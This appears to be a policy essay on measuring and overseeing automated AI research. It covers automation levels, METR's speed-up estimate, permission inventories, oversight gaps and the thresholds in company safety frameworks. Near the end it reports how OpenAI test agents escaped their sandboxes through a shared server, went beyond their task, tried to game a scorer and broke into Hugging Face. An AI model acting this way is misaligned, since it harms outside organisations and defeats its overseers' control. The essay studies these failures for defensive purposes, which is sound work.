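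The share of merged code is easier to count, but it leaves out how important each piece of code is and who decided it was needed. Press reports on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, also disagreed about the number. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder reported over 90 percent. A reader who relied on The Decoder would see no change between June and November. The measure is also close to its maximum. If it rose from 90 to 99 percent, the share written by people would fall to a tenth of what it was, but the published number would rise by only nine points.

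Figures from different companies are hard to compare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites an Alphabet statement that AI generates half of the new code at Google. But Google's code runs many products unrelated to AI research, and the company may not keep all the code that agents generate.

Anthropic's snapshot count of 30,000 agents at work doesn't measure how much each one did. Claude's sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. If the count includes waiting sessions, only about 6,000 agents were active at a typical moment.

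OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays does account for the amount of agent effort. When the ratio was 3.1, agents supplied 76 percent of the combined workdays, and when it was 5.7, they supplied 85 percent. But a day spent on a failed approach counts the same as a day that produced a discovery, and the ratio can rise because the company runs more agents, even if people hand over no further tasks. OpenAI also publishes its agents' success rates on the kinds of task in Epoch AI's list, but it has not published automation levels.

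Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that agents will take over the remaining tasks about as readily as the earlier ones. This assumption is doubtful if companies hand over the easiest tasks first, though better models could make the hard tasks easier.

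### Why averages mislead

Agents can run almost all of one line of research even when their average share of a company's work is low. Suppose a company has 20 lines of research with 100 tasks each, and agents lead 100 of the 2,000 tasks. Their average share is 5 percent, but those 100 tasks could all be in the same line.

The first company has five agent-led tasks in each line of research. People closely direct the other 95, so they would probably notice if the work started to look strange. The second company gives agents all 100 tasks in a single line, which prepares training data for its next model. Agents choose what to test, run the experiments and interpret the results, while people only supervise and approve. Both companies report 5 percent, but only the second has a line where an agent's mistake could pass from one step to the next with no person working on any step.

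Pistillo and colleagues call this a closed loop. They want companies to report an automation level for each type of task, and to flag any line of research in which every task is at AL4 or above. Anthropic has so far published only company-wide shares. This flag would catch the second company, but a company could avoid being flagged by leaving one trivial task in each line of research to a person. So it would be wise to also check which tasks people still do.

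An average can also overstate how much of people's work agents have taken over. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and agents lead 10 of them. The team then lets agents run 300 small experiments that nobody previously had time for. Agents now lead 310 of 400 tasks, or 78 percent, but people still do the same 90 tasks. Pistillo and colleagues expect ratios of AI work to human work to become inflated in this way because agents work so quickly and do so much.

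Weighting all tasks equally also ignores how much each one matters. If the same team handed over to agents a single monthly decision about what goes into the next model, the measured share of work done by agents would hardly change, even though that decision might matter more than all 300 experiments. A company can address this by listing its most consequential tasks separately and reporting who does each one.

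### METR's assessment at Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether research is going faster. METR tried to find this out at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount, code and spending on agents. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

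METR started with an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests, and estimated that it grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, then used interviews, surveys and usage data to judge how much of the change came from AI. Overall, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

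That range matters to a company scheduling safeguards. A gain in ability that used to take six months would take about four and a half months at 1.3 times the old pace, but only two months at 3 times. If the next safeguard takes three months to build, it would be ready in time at the slower pace but a month late at the faster one.

Measurement is difficult partly because the newest models are not public. thezvi reports that Anthropic's documentation gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and, later, about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October. An outsider who relied on released models would have underestimated the pace.

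Infobae reports that METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. Causes other than AI probably also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

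Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model gave a far higher number in informal polls, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual productivity is different from the pace of the whole company. For example, if half of a project's time goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments, making only the staff work 12 times as fast makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the answer of 12 is accurate, it could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate.

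The interviews support one part of Anthropic's account, that none of its measured work had reached AL5. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR's report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full report might not have reached METR's conclusion.

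An earlier episode shows why outside access is still worth having. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. Readers could not tell from the public wording how close the estimate was to a doubling, though the wording was not false. How close it was matters if a company ties stricter measures to a particular number.

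METR's assessment also doesn't verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR had planned to check this, but the check was dropped from the scope partway through. It would have tested whether safety research was getting enough resources to keep up with the acceleration that METR found. To judge that, the public still depends on what Anthropic reports about its own allocation.

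Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", ETV Bharat reported. He said it would cover the speed of progress and where the company stands against its safety policy.

### An inventory of permissions

Automation levels describe how independently an agent works, but not what it could damage. An agent that works alone on a speed problem may have no way to affect how the company trains or tests its next model. An agent that designs new models needs far more access, even if it works at the same automation level. So a company also needs a list of what each agent may do without asking.

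Pistillo and colleagues suggest recording access to training runs and to test suites, and the computing power that agents can spend on experiments at their own discretion. Code belongs in the inventory too, since changes to shared code can affect many other projects. An inventory for two agents might look like this, with invented entries:

| Permission | Agent that speeds up code | Agent that designs models |
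|---|---|---|
| Code | Can edit one part of the codebase | Can edit the training code |
| Training runs | None | Can start small runs |
| Test suites | Can run speed tests | Can run and edit safety tests |
| Computing power without approval | 50 chip-hours a day | 5,000 chip-hours a day |

The most worrying entry for the second agent is its permission to edit safety tests. Because it also has access to training, it could influence both what a new model learns and whether the company notices a problem. The company might miss this combination if its inventory kept training and testing on separate lists with different owners.

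Computing power should have its own entry because it limits how many experiments an agent can run and how large they can be. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate from an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than there is today.

Small allowances can add up. If each of 30,000 agents could use 10 chip-hours a day (an invented figure) without approval, they could keep 12,500 chips running around the clock. That much computing power could end up outside human control without anyone intending it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the measure to cover groups of agents that can coordinate as well as single agents. The same problem arises when an agent can start other agents, because if each new agent gets its own allowance, the limit on the first one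 does little to limit their total use.

The inventory should also show what agents can reach in practice, because agents have sometimes got past restrictions meant to contain them. A list compiled only from the company's settings describes what the company meant to allow. Comparing that list with test results and activity logs would show where agents can get past the limits and which permissions they never use. The company could withdraw the unused permissions with little disruption to its research.

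### How much oversight an agent needs

The two measurements are most useful together. Pistillo and colleagues plot agents' autonomy on one axis and their permissions on the other, and consider the risk greatest where both are high. They draw on *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, which the research organisation RAND published in October 2026. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the RAND paper identifies an agent's level of autonomy as one factor that determines how much oversight it needs. They also cite the paper in support of measuring what agents may act on without approval.

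The plot helps separate agents that a single score would lump together. If an agent has broad access but a person directs each step, that person has a chance to stop harmful actions. If an agent works alone but can only edit one small program, it can do only limited harm. An agent with both broad access and autonomy needs the most oversight, because no person is closely following work that could affect a great deal. To find these agents, a company needs to measure both access and autonomy for each agent. If it knew only that agents lead 26 percent of its research and that 5 percent of agents can start training runs, it could not tell whether those were the same agents.

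Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing agents' work for errors. They distinguish oversight from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools available, because a company may have the capacity but decide it is not worth using.

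Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap. Agents produce extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, and they can free researchers to spend more time on review. But they produce more work to review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

The gap between the hours of review that agents' work needs and the hours staff provide can widen even when review gets faster. In a simplified example with invented numbers, agents make 1,000 code changes a month, and each needs half an hour of review. Staff provide 400 of the 500 hours needed, which leaves a gap of 100 hours. Better tools then cut the review time to 18 minutes per change, but agents now make 2,000 changes a month, which need 600 hours of review. If staff still provide 400 hours, the gap doubles to 200. A company that measured only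 review speed would think oversight had improved.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rank some by the effort they require. To measure how automation affects oversight, they suggest that companies start by listing AI permissions, recording how researchers spend their time, and tracking the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Counting incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight takes somewhat more effort. The most demanding oversight metric is a retrospective study of how effective oversight has been. This is a drawback because the easier metrics can show that people spend time on review, but not whether they catch errors.

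To measure the extent of automation, Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers, recording how computing power is distributed, and tracking what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. They consider these data fairly straightforward to collect. Each measure is ambiguous alone, since a company might spend more on computers simply to train a larger model. Combining measures is more informative. For example, Chan and colleagues would consider it a significant concern if agents took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in the agents' work.

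They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. Safety may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. Staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks are the simplest ways to make the comparison, although METR's experience with Anthropic's polls suggests caution about the surveys. Randomised trials, which compare people and AI on the same work, would give firmer evidence but take much more effort.

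Records of how researchers spend their time could show how they use the hours that agents save them. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might use those hours to advance capabilities instead of checking the agents' work, in which case automation would increase the need for oversight without increasing the amount of it.

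## Setting the levels at which stricter measures begin

Measuring automation helps only if a company has decided what it will do when the numbers rise. AI companies usually write that decision as an if-then rule, which requires specific safeguards to be in place if a model's ability or the degree of automation reaches a stated level. When the level describes what a model can do, they call it a capability threshold.

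A company could decide, for instance, that once agents lead every task in a line of research (AL4), a named person must approve any training run the agents start. Managers would then know what approval system to build and roughly when they will need it.

People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on a rule like this. A manager who thinks agents will never run a whole line of research can accept it because she expects it never to take effect. A colleague who expects agents to do so next year can accept it because it requires the safeguard he wants. They also settle the question before a product launch depends on the answer. But the rule protects the company only if the people who wrote it guessed the dangerous level roughly right and somebody knows how to build the safeguard.

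### What to measure, and at what stage

Whoever writes a rule has to choose what to measure, how much margin to leave, and whether the rule applies at release, at internal deployment or during training.

Tests of a model's ability can give the earliest warning, because staff can run them before anyone relies on the model. But the results become harder to interpret as models approach the threshold. Anthropic used to have a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of it, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. The company still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. This seems sensible, because it did much of the extra work without waiting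 to be sure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The pace of AI progress is a more direct measure of what people fear about automated research, which is that new dangers will arrive faster than safeguards. But changes in pace show up late. METR's estimate that Anthropic had sped up from October 2025 came a year after the speedup began.

A rule can also combine ability with access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems widely used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model can therefore cross this threshold without becoming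 more capable, if the company relies on it more or gives it more access.

A rule that begins at release doesn't cover what an agent does inside the company beforehand. Release was the natural starting point when the main worry was that customers would misuse a product. A rule that begins at internal deployment still doesn't cover training and testing, when a model may already have tools. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

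OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

### How early the work has to start

The faster a company's models improve, the lower the level of ability at which it must start building a slow safeguard. If ability doubles every *D* months and the safeguard takes *L* months to build, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) in that time. The company must therefore start when ability is at 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the level at which it needs the safeguard.

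One common measure of a model's ability is the length of the longest tasks it completes about half the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every 4 months and a safeguard takes 6 months to build. Task length will grow 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times, during the work, so the company has to start building at about 35 percent of the length at which it needs the safeguard. If it needs the safeguard once agents can handle 40-hour tasks, it should start when they can handle 14-hour ones.

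The company may also find out late that it has reached the starting point. If it tests its models every six months, their abilities could pass that point just after one test, and nobody would know until the next. The last column of the table allows for this delay.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 6-month build | Start at this share of the level | Start at this share if tests are 6 months apart |
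|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times | 25% | 6% |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 35% | 12.5% |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 55% | 30% |

With a doubling time of three months and a test every six months, the company would have to start stricter measures at 6 percent of the dangerous level, when the danger would look remote. Testing more often is probably the easiest remedy. But tests take time, and in October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had encouraged frequent tests over thorough ones.

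A wrong forecast can also make a safeguard late. If the company starts preparing the safeguard at 35 percent because it expects a doubling every 4 months, but doubling takes only 3, the safeguard will be six weeks late.

Anthropic's early policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and more efficient algorithms. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because, it said, its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

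A fixed buffer also lasts for less time as progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from computing power and threefold from efficiency. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, and the same buffer lasts less than five months. A safeguard that takes six months to prepare would then be late, although it would have been ready in time at the normal pace.

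These calculations measure ability by task length alone, which is only a stand-in for risk. An agent that can do 8-hour tasks is not twice as dangerous as one that can do 4-hour tasks. The harm it could do depends on its permissions, whether it is misaligned and what the monitors catch, and none of these has to change when task length does. Some harmful acts, such as deleting a log, take minutes. An agent may also be much better at writing code than at deceiving a reviewer. Nobody knows whether a particular safeguard becomes necessary at 40 hours rather than 20 or 80. If the true figure is 20, starting work on the safeguard at 14 leaves the company only about two months to build it. The calculations are most useful for showing that a company should start well before a threshold, and for comparing safeguards that take different times to build.

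### The three companies' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework of if-then rules with thresholds for automated AI research. The OpenAI terms below come from the April 2025 version of its framework. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Google DeepMind terms come from the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework.

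| Company and level | Threshold | Safeguards | Rule for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Logs and AI analysis of all critical development work; ambitious security research; alignment assessments; stronger attacks on its own safeguards; externally reviewed risk reports | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
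| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security at OpenAI's High standard | Protections against misalignment when staff use the model heavily for research |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Applies during development |
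| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past | Heightened security and a safety case | Review the safety case before large-scale internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Stricter security than for acceleration, and a safety case | Review the safety case before large-scale internal deployment |

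Some thresholds are much higher than others. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's pace, about double, is close to Anthropic's own threshold. A company moving at that pace would be well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, although Anthropic and OpenAI measure from different baselines. An agent that helped with everything but could not replace a team might also cross OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold without reaching either company's threshold for full automation.

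For Anthropic's doubling to count, the pace must be twice both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the change. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic can count a doubling that it "observes or expects", so it doesn't have to wait for the speed-up to happen.

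Google DeepMind builds its margin into its tests by setting an alert level below each threshold, meant to warn staff that a model may reach the threshold before the next round of testing. The last column of the lead-time table uses the same idea, though the company still has to estimate how fast its models will improve.

The safeguards in Anthropic's row are the company's own plans. It also recommends much more demanding standards for the whole industry. Developers would have to make a strong argument that neither teams backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. They would also have to argue that their models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, while allowing for the chance that AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards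 alone.

The rules for internal use are weaker than those for release. Anthropic's rule mainly requires disclosure, and the company can start using a model before publishing its analysis. At a minimum, its regular risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". None of Anthropic's measured research had reached that level in August, so this minimum would not have covered the models then in use. The reports would have had to cover them only if the company judged that their risks significantly exceeded those of earlier models.

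Google DeepMind puts the review before internal use, which is better timing, but the company decides what counts as large-scale. OpenAI's High level also formally covers heavy internal use, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the required protections against misalignment. At the time, OpenAI was already treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity.

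### What Anthropic changed about pausing

For more than two years, Anthropic's policy rested on what its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. If the safeguards were late, Anthropic was supposed to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, describe this as a commitment to pause development.

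Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
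- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, which may be when a pause would matter most. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so.

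Anthropic's main reason is that overall risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of specific controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. This leaves room for better safeguards, but Anthropic admits that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

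Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had written a report in favour of if-then commitments, defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Critics replied that Anthropic staff had created that impression by describing the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting outsiders to hold the company to it.

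The escape clause was real, but people decide how far to trust a company partly by what its staff tell them, and some of those people now have reason to discount its other promises. The stronger objection is that if each company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, one careless release can lower the standard for everyone. Fortune (2025) reported a change under which OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic answers that a pause by one company doesn't prevent this either. That may be right, but then the policy needs rules that bind rivals too, and Anthropic can only recommend those.

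Anthropic did add a requirement for cases where it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those other developers impose anyway. In those cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, to approve the risk report too.

### The Astra designation

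OpenAI applied one of its own rules on 7 August 2026, when it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its upcoming model. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

OpenAI acted because it could not rule the ability out, without waiting for proof that the model had it. It widened its monitoring and applied its strictest security to the model. On 18 August it announced tighter isolation and stricter limits on network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

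The rule for safeguards during development took effect when much of Astra's development was done and the model was already capable enough to cause alarm. By then, agents supplied most of the workdays in OpenAI's research organisation, and its monitoring had gaps. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

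The 2025 framework also did not specify the safeguards needed at the Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so OpenAI had to work out much of its response when it already had the model. OpenAI said that the Astra evidence, the Hugging Face incident and rapid progress in its internal research had together "added urgency" to its work on safeguards. The designation therefore led to action, but it also shows the problem with leaving the "then" half of an if-then rule for later. A company can avoid this by describing and testing the Critical safeguards while its models are still at High.

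### A limit on the speed of development

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, has proposed limiting the speed of development. Ordinary thresholds set the safeguards a company needs at a given level of capability. A speed limit would slow progress when models improve too quickly, giving the company time to build those safeguards.

The lead-time arithmetic gives one way to set such a limit. If a company starts work on a safeguard at half the level that calls for it, and the work takes six months, ability must take at least six months to double. If the company starts at 35 percent of the level, ability can double every four months, and at 25 percent, every three months. A company that prepares earlier can therefore safely go faster, which gives it a reason to prepare early. To stay within the limit, it could run fewer experiments or give its agents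 less computing power.

The speed of progress is hard to measure. If Anthropic had set itself a limit of twice its old pace, METR's estimate would have been too uncertain to show whether the company was over it. A single discovery could also raise AI capabilities before anyone had time to slow down. The company could deal with both problems by setting the limit well below the speed it thinks dangerous, but a lower limit would restrict its work more.

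Competition makes a speed limit even harder to adopt. Anthropic filed its plans for a stock market listing in October 2026, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as saying that the company would not slow down on its own and would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Its founders did tell investors that safe development might require slowing the advance of capabilities, especially when AI itself drives it, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. A speed limit therefore looks more plausible as a rule for the whole industry than as one company's promise.

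### Who decides that a company has crossed its line

A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them, and it has the most reason to do so when one is about to become inconvenient. Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times:

- In October 2024 it introduced a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.
- In March 2025 it split this in two, one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically speeding up progress.
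- In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and described the acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year.
- In April 2026 it clarified that it meant doubling the progress in AI's overall abilities and not the productivity of researchers.
- In July 2026 it ruled out counting cases in which the overall pace of progress was constant or slowing.

The April wording resolved an ambiguity by choosing the test that is harder to meet, since doubling what researchers produce does not necessarily double the pace of progress. An example shows the effect of the July change. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, but people alone would now manage only 5 because the easy improvements have run out. AI brings the total back up to 10. This is double the pace without AI, but the company has not crossed its threshold because the total is no higher than before.

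Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress may simply continue. This is sensible as a forecast, but it leaves the threshold a poor guide to oversight. In the example, half of all progress depends on agents, and the company would need to check their work as carefully as it would if total progress had doubled. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. An obvious candidate would be a threshold based on the share of research that agents lead.

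Anthropic has some protections against rewriting its thresholds for convenience. Its board has to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes each change by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see when a threshold has changed, but they can't block the change.

The events of late 2026 are some evidence that Anthropic does not always interpret its rules in its own favour. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. On 2 November, a few days after METR finished its investigation, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in a second amendment, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". *Derived from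 Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both versions. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model while the other statement is about where the company's research is heading.

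Three months passed between the August report and the November determination, half the time needed for a safeguard that takes six months. Anthropic had begun some of the work much earlier. By April it had launched the ambitious security projects its policy calls for. In October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, which was meant to outperform the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original target as 1 January 2027, seven weeks after the determination. The system was compared with those outsiders on safeguards against biological weapons, so completing it does little to protect the company from its own agents.

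Admitting that it had crossed the threshold committed Anthropic to less than it would have under a policy with a general promise to pause. Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors' safeguards are demonstrably strong. It also may not need an outside review yet. Anthropic must have one whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, a term it applies to individual models that cross the threshold. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it, so on a literal reading the review requirement would begin only with a later model, even though the company says it has already met the threshold.

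## Limiting what agents and intruders can reach

Once a company crosses one of its thresholds, it has to tighten the limits on what its agents can read, change, run or send. Those limits should hold even if the agents try to get around them. Such limits failed at OpenAI in July 2026, and the accounts that OpenAI and METR published in August show which parts of the design were weakest.

### The Hugging Face incident

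OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from the internet, OpenAI's own systems and one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and did not intend to release, carried out most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

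The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat and found that they shared access to an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Most already had the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its scorer did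 not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent traffic knocks out the shared server; staff find that agents had gained administrator control, block the known flaws and rebuild it |
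| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests; agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert prompts an investigation; OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the break-in, and it connected its agents to the break-in four days after the victim announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, although the staff who investigated the June alert had found it.

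The account of these early warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. It has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to a Reuters report cited in Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

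The main weakness was a design in which the sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could all reach a server that did, and many used the same credentials for it. When OpenAI rebuilt the server, it closed the flaws it knew about and removed the shared credentials, but the sandboxes could still reach a common server connected to the internet. About two days later, the agents got back on the internet by another route.

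### Tests that were connected by mistake

Other companies' agents also reached real systems during tests, but in simpler ways. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had entered outside systems during cyber tests, and that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a real website, read information and changed its database. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also names Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI.

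For a test of OpenAI's models, the company Irregular invented a target for them to attack, but the target's name matched a real website, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI says a model mistook the real site for part of the exercise and appeared to exploit a basic flaw in it.

A company could prevent many such accidents by checking before each run that the environment has no outside connection and that the invented targets do not really exist. Those checks would not have stopped the July agents, which used flaws that nobody knew about. Some of those agents recognised that the attack was probably outside their task but carried on, while a few refused to take part. A company therefore needs both tests that are set up correctly and barriers that hold against an agent searching for a way out.

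### What to tighten as agents gain autonomy

The table shows one way to tighten the main limits, using the automation levels described earlier. It draws on OpenAI's changes since July, but no company has published this schedule.

| Limit | A person closely directs the work (AL3) | An agent leads the work (AL4 and above) |
|---|---|---|
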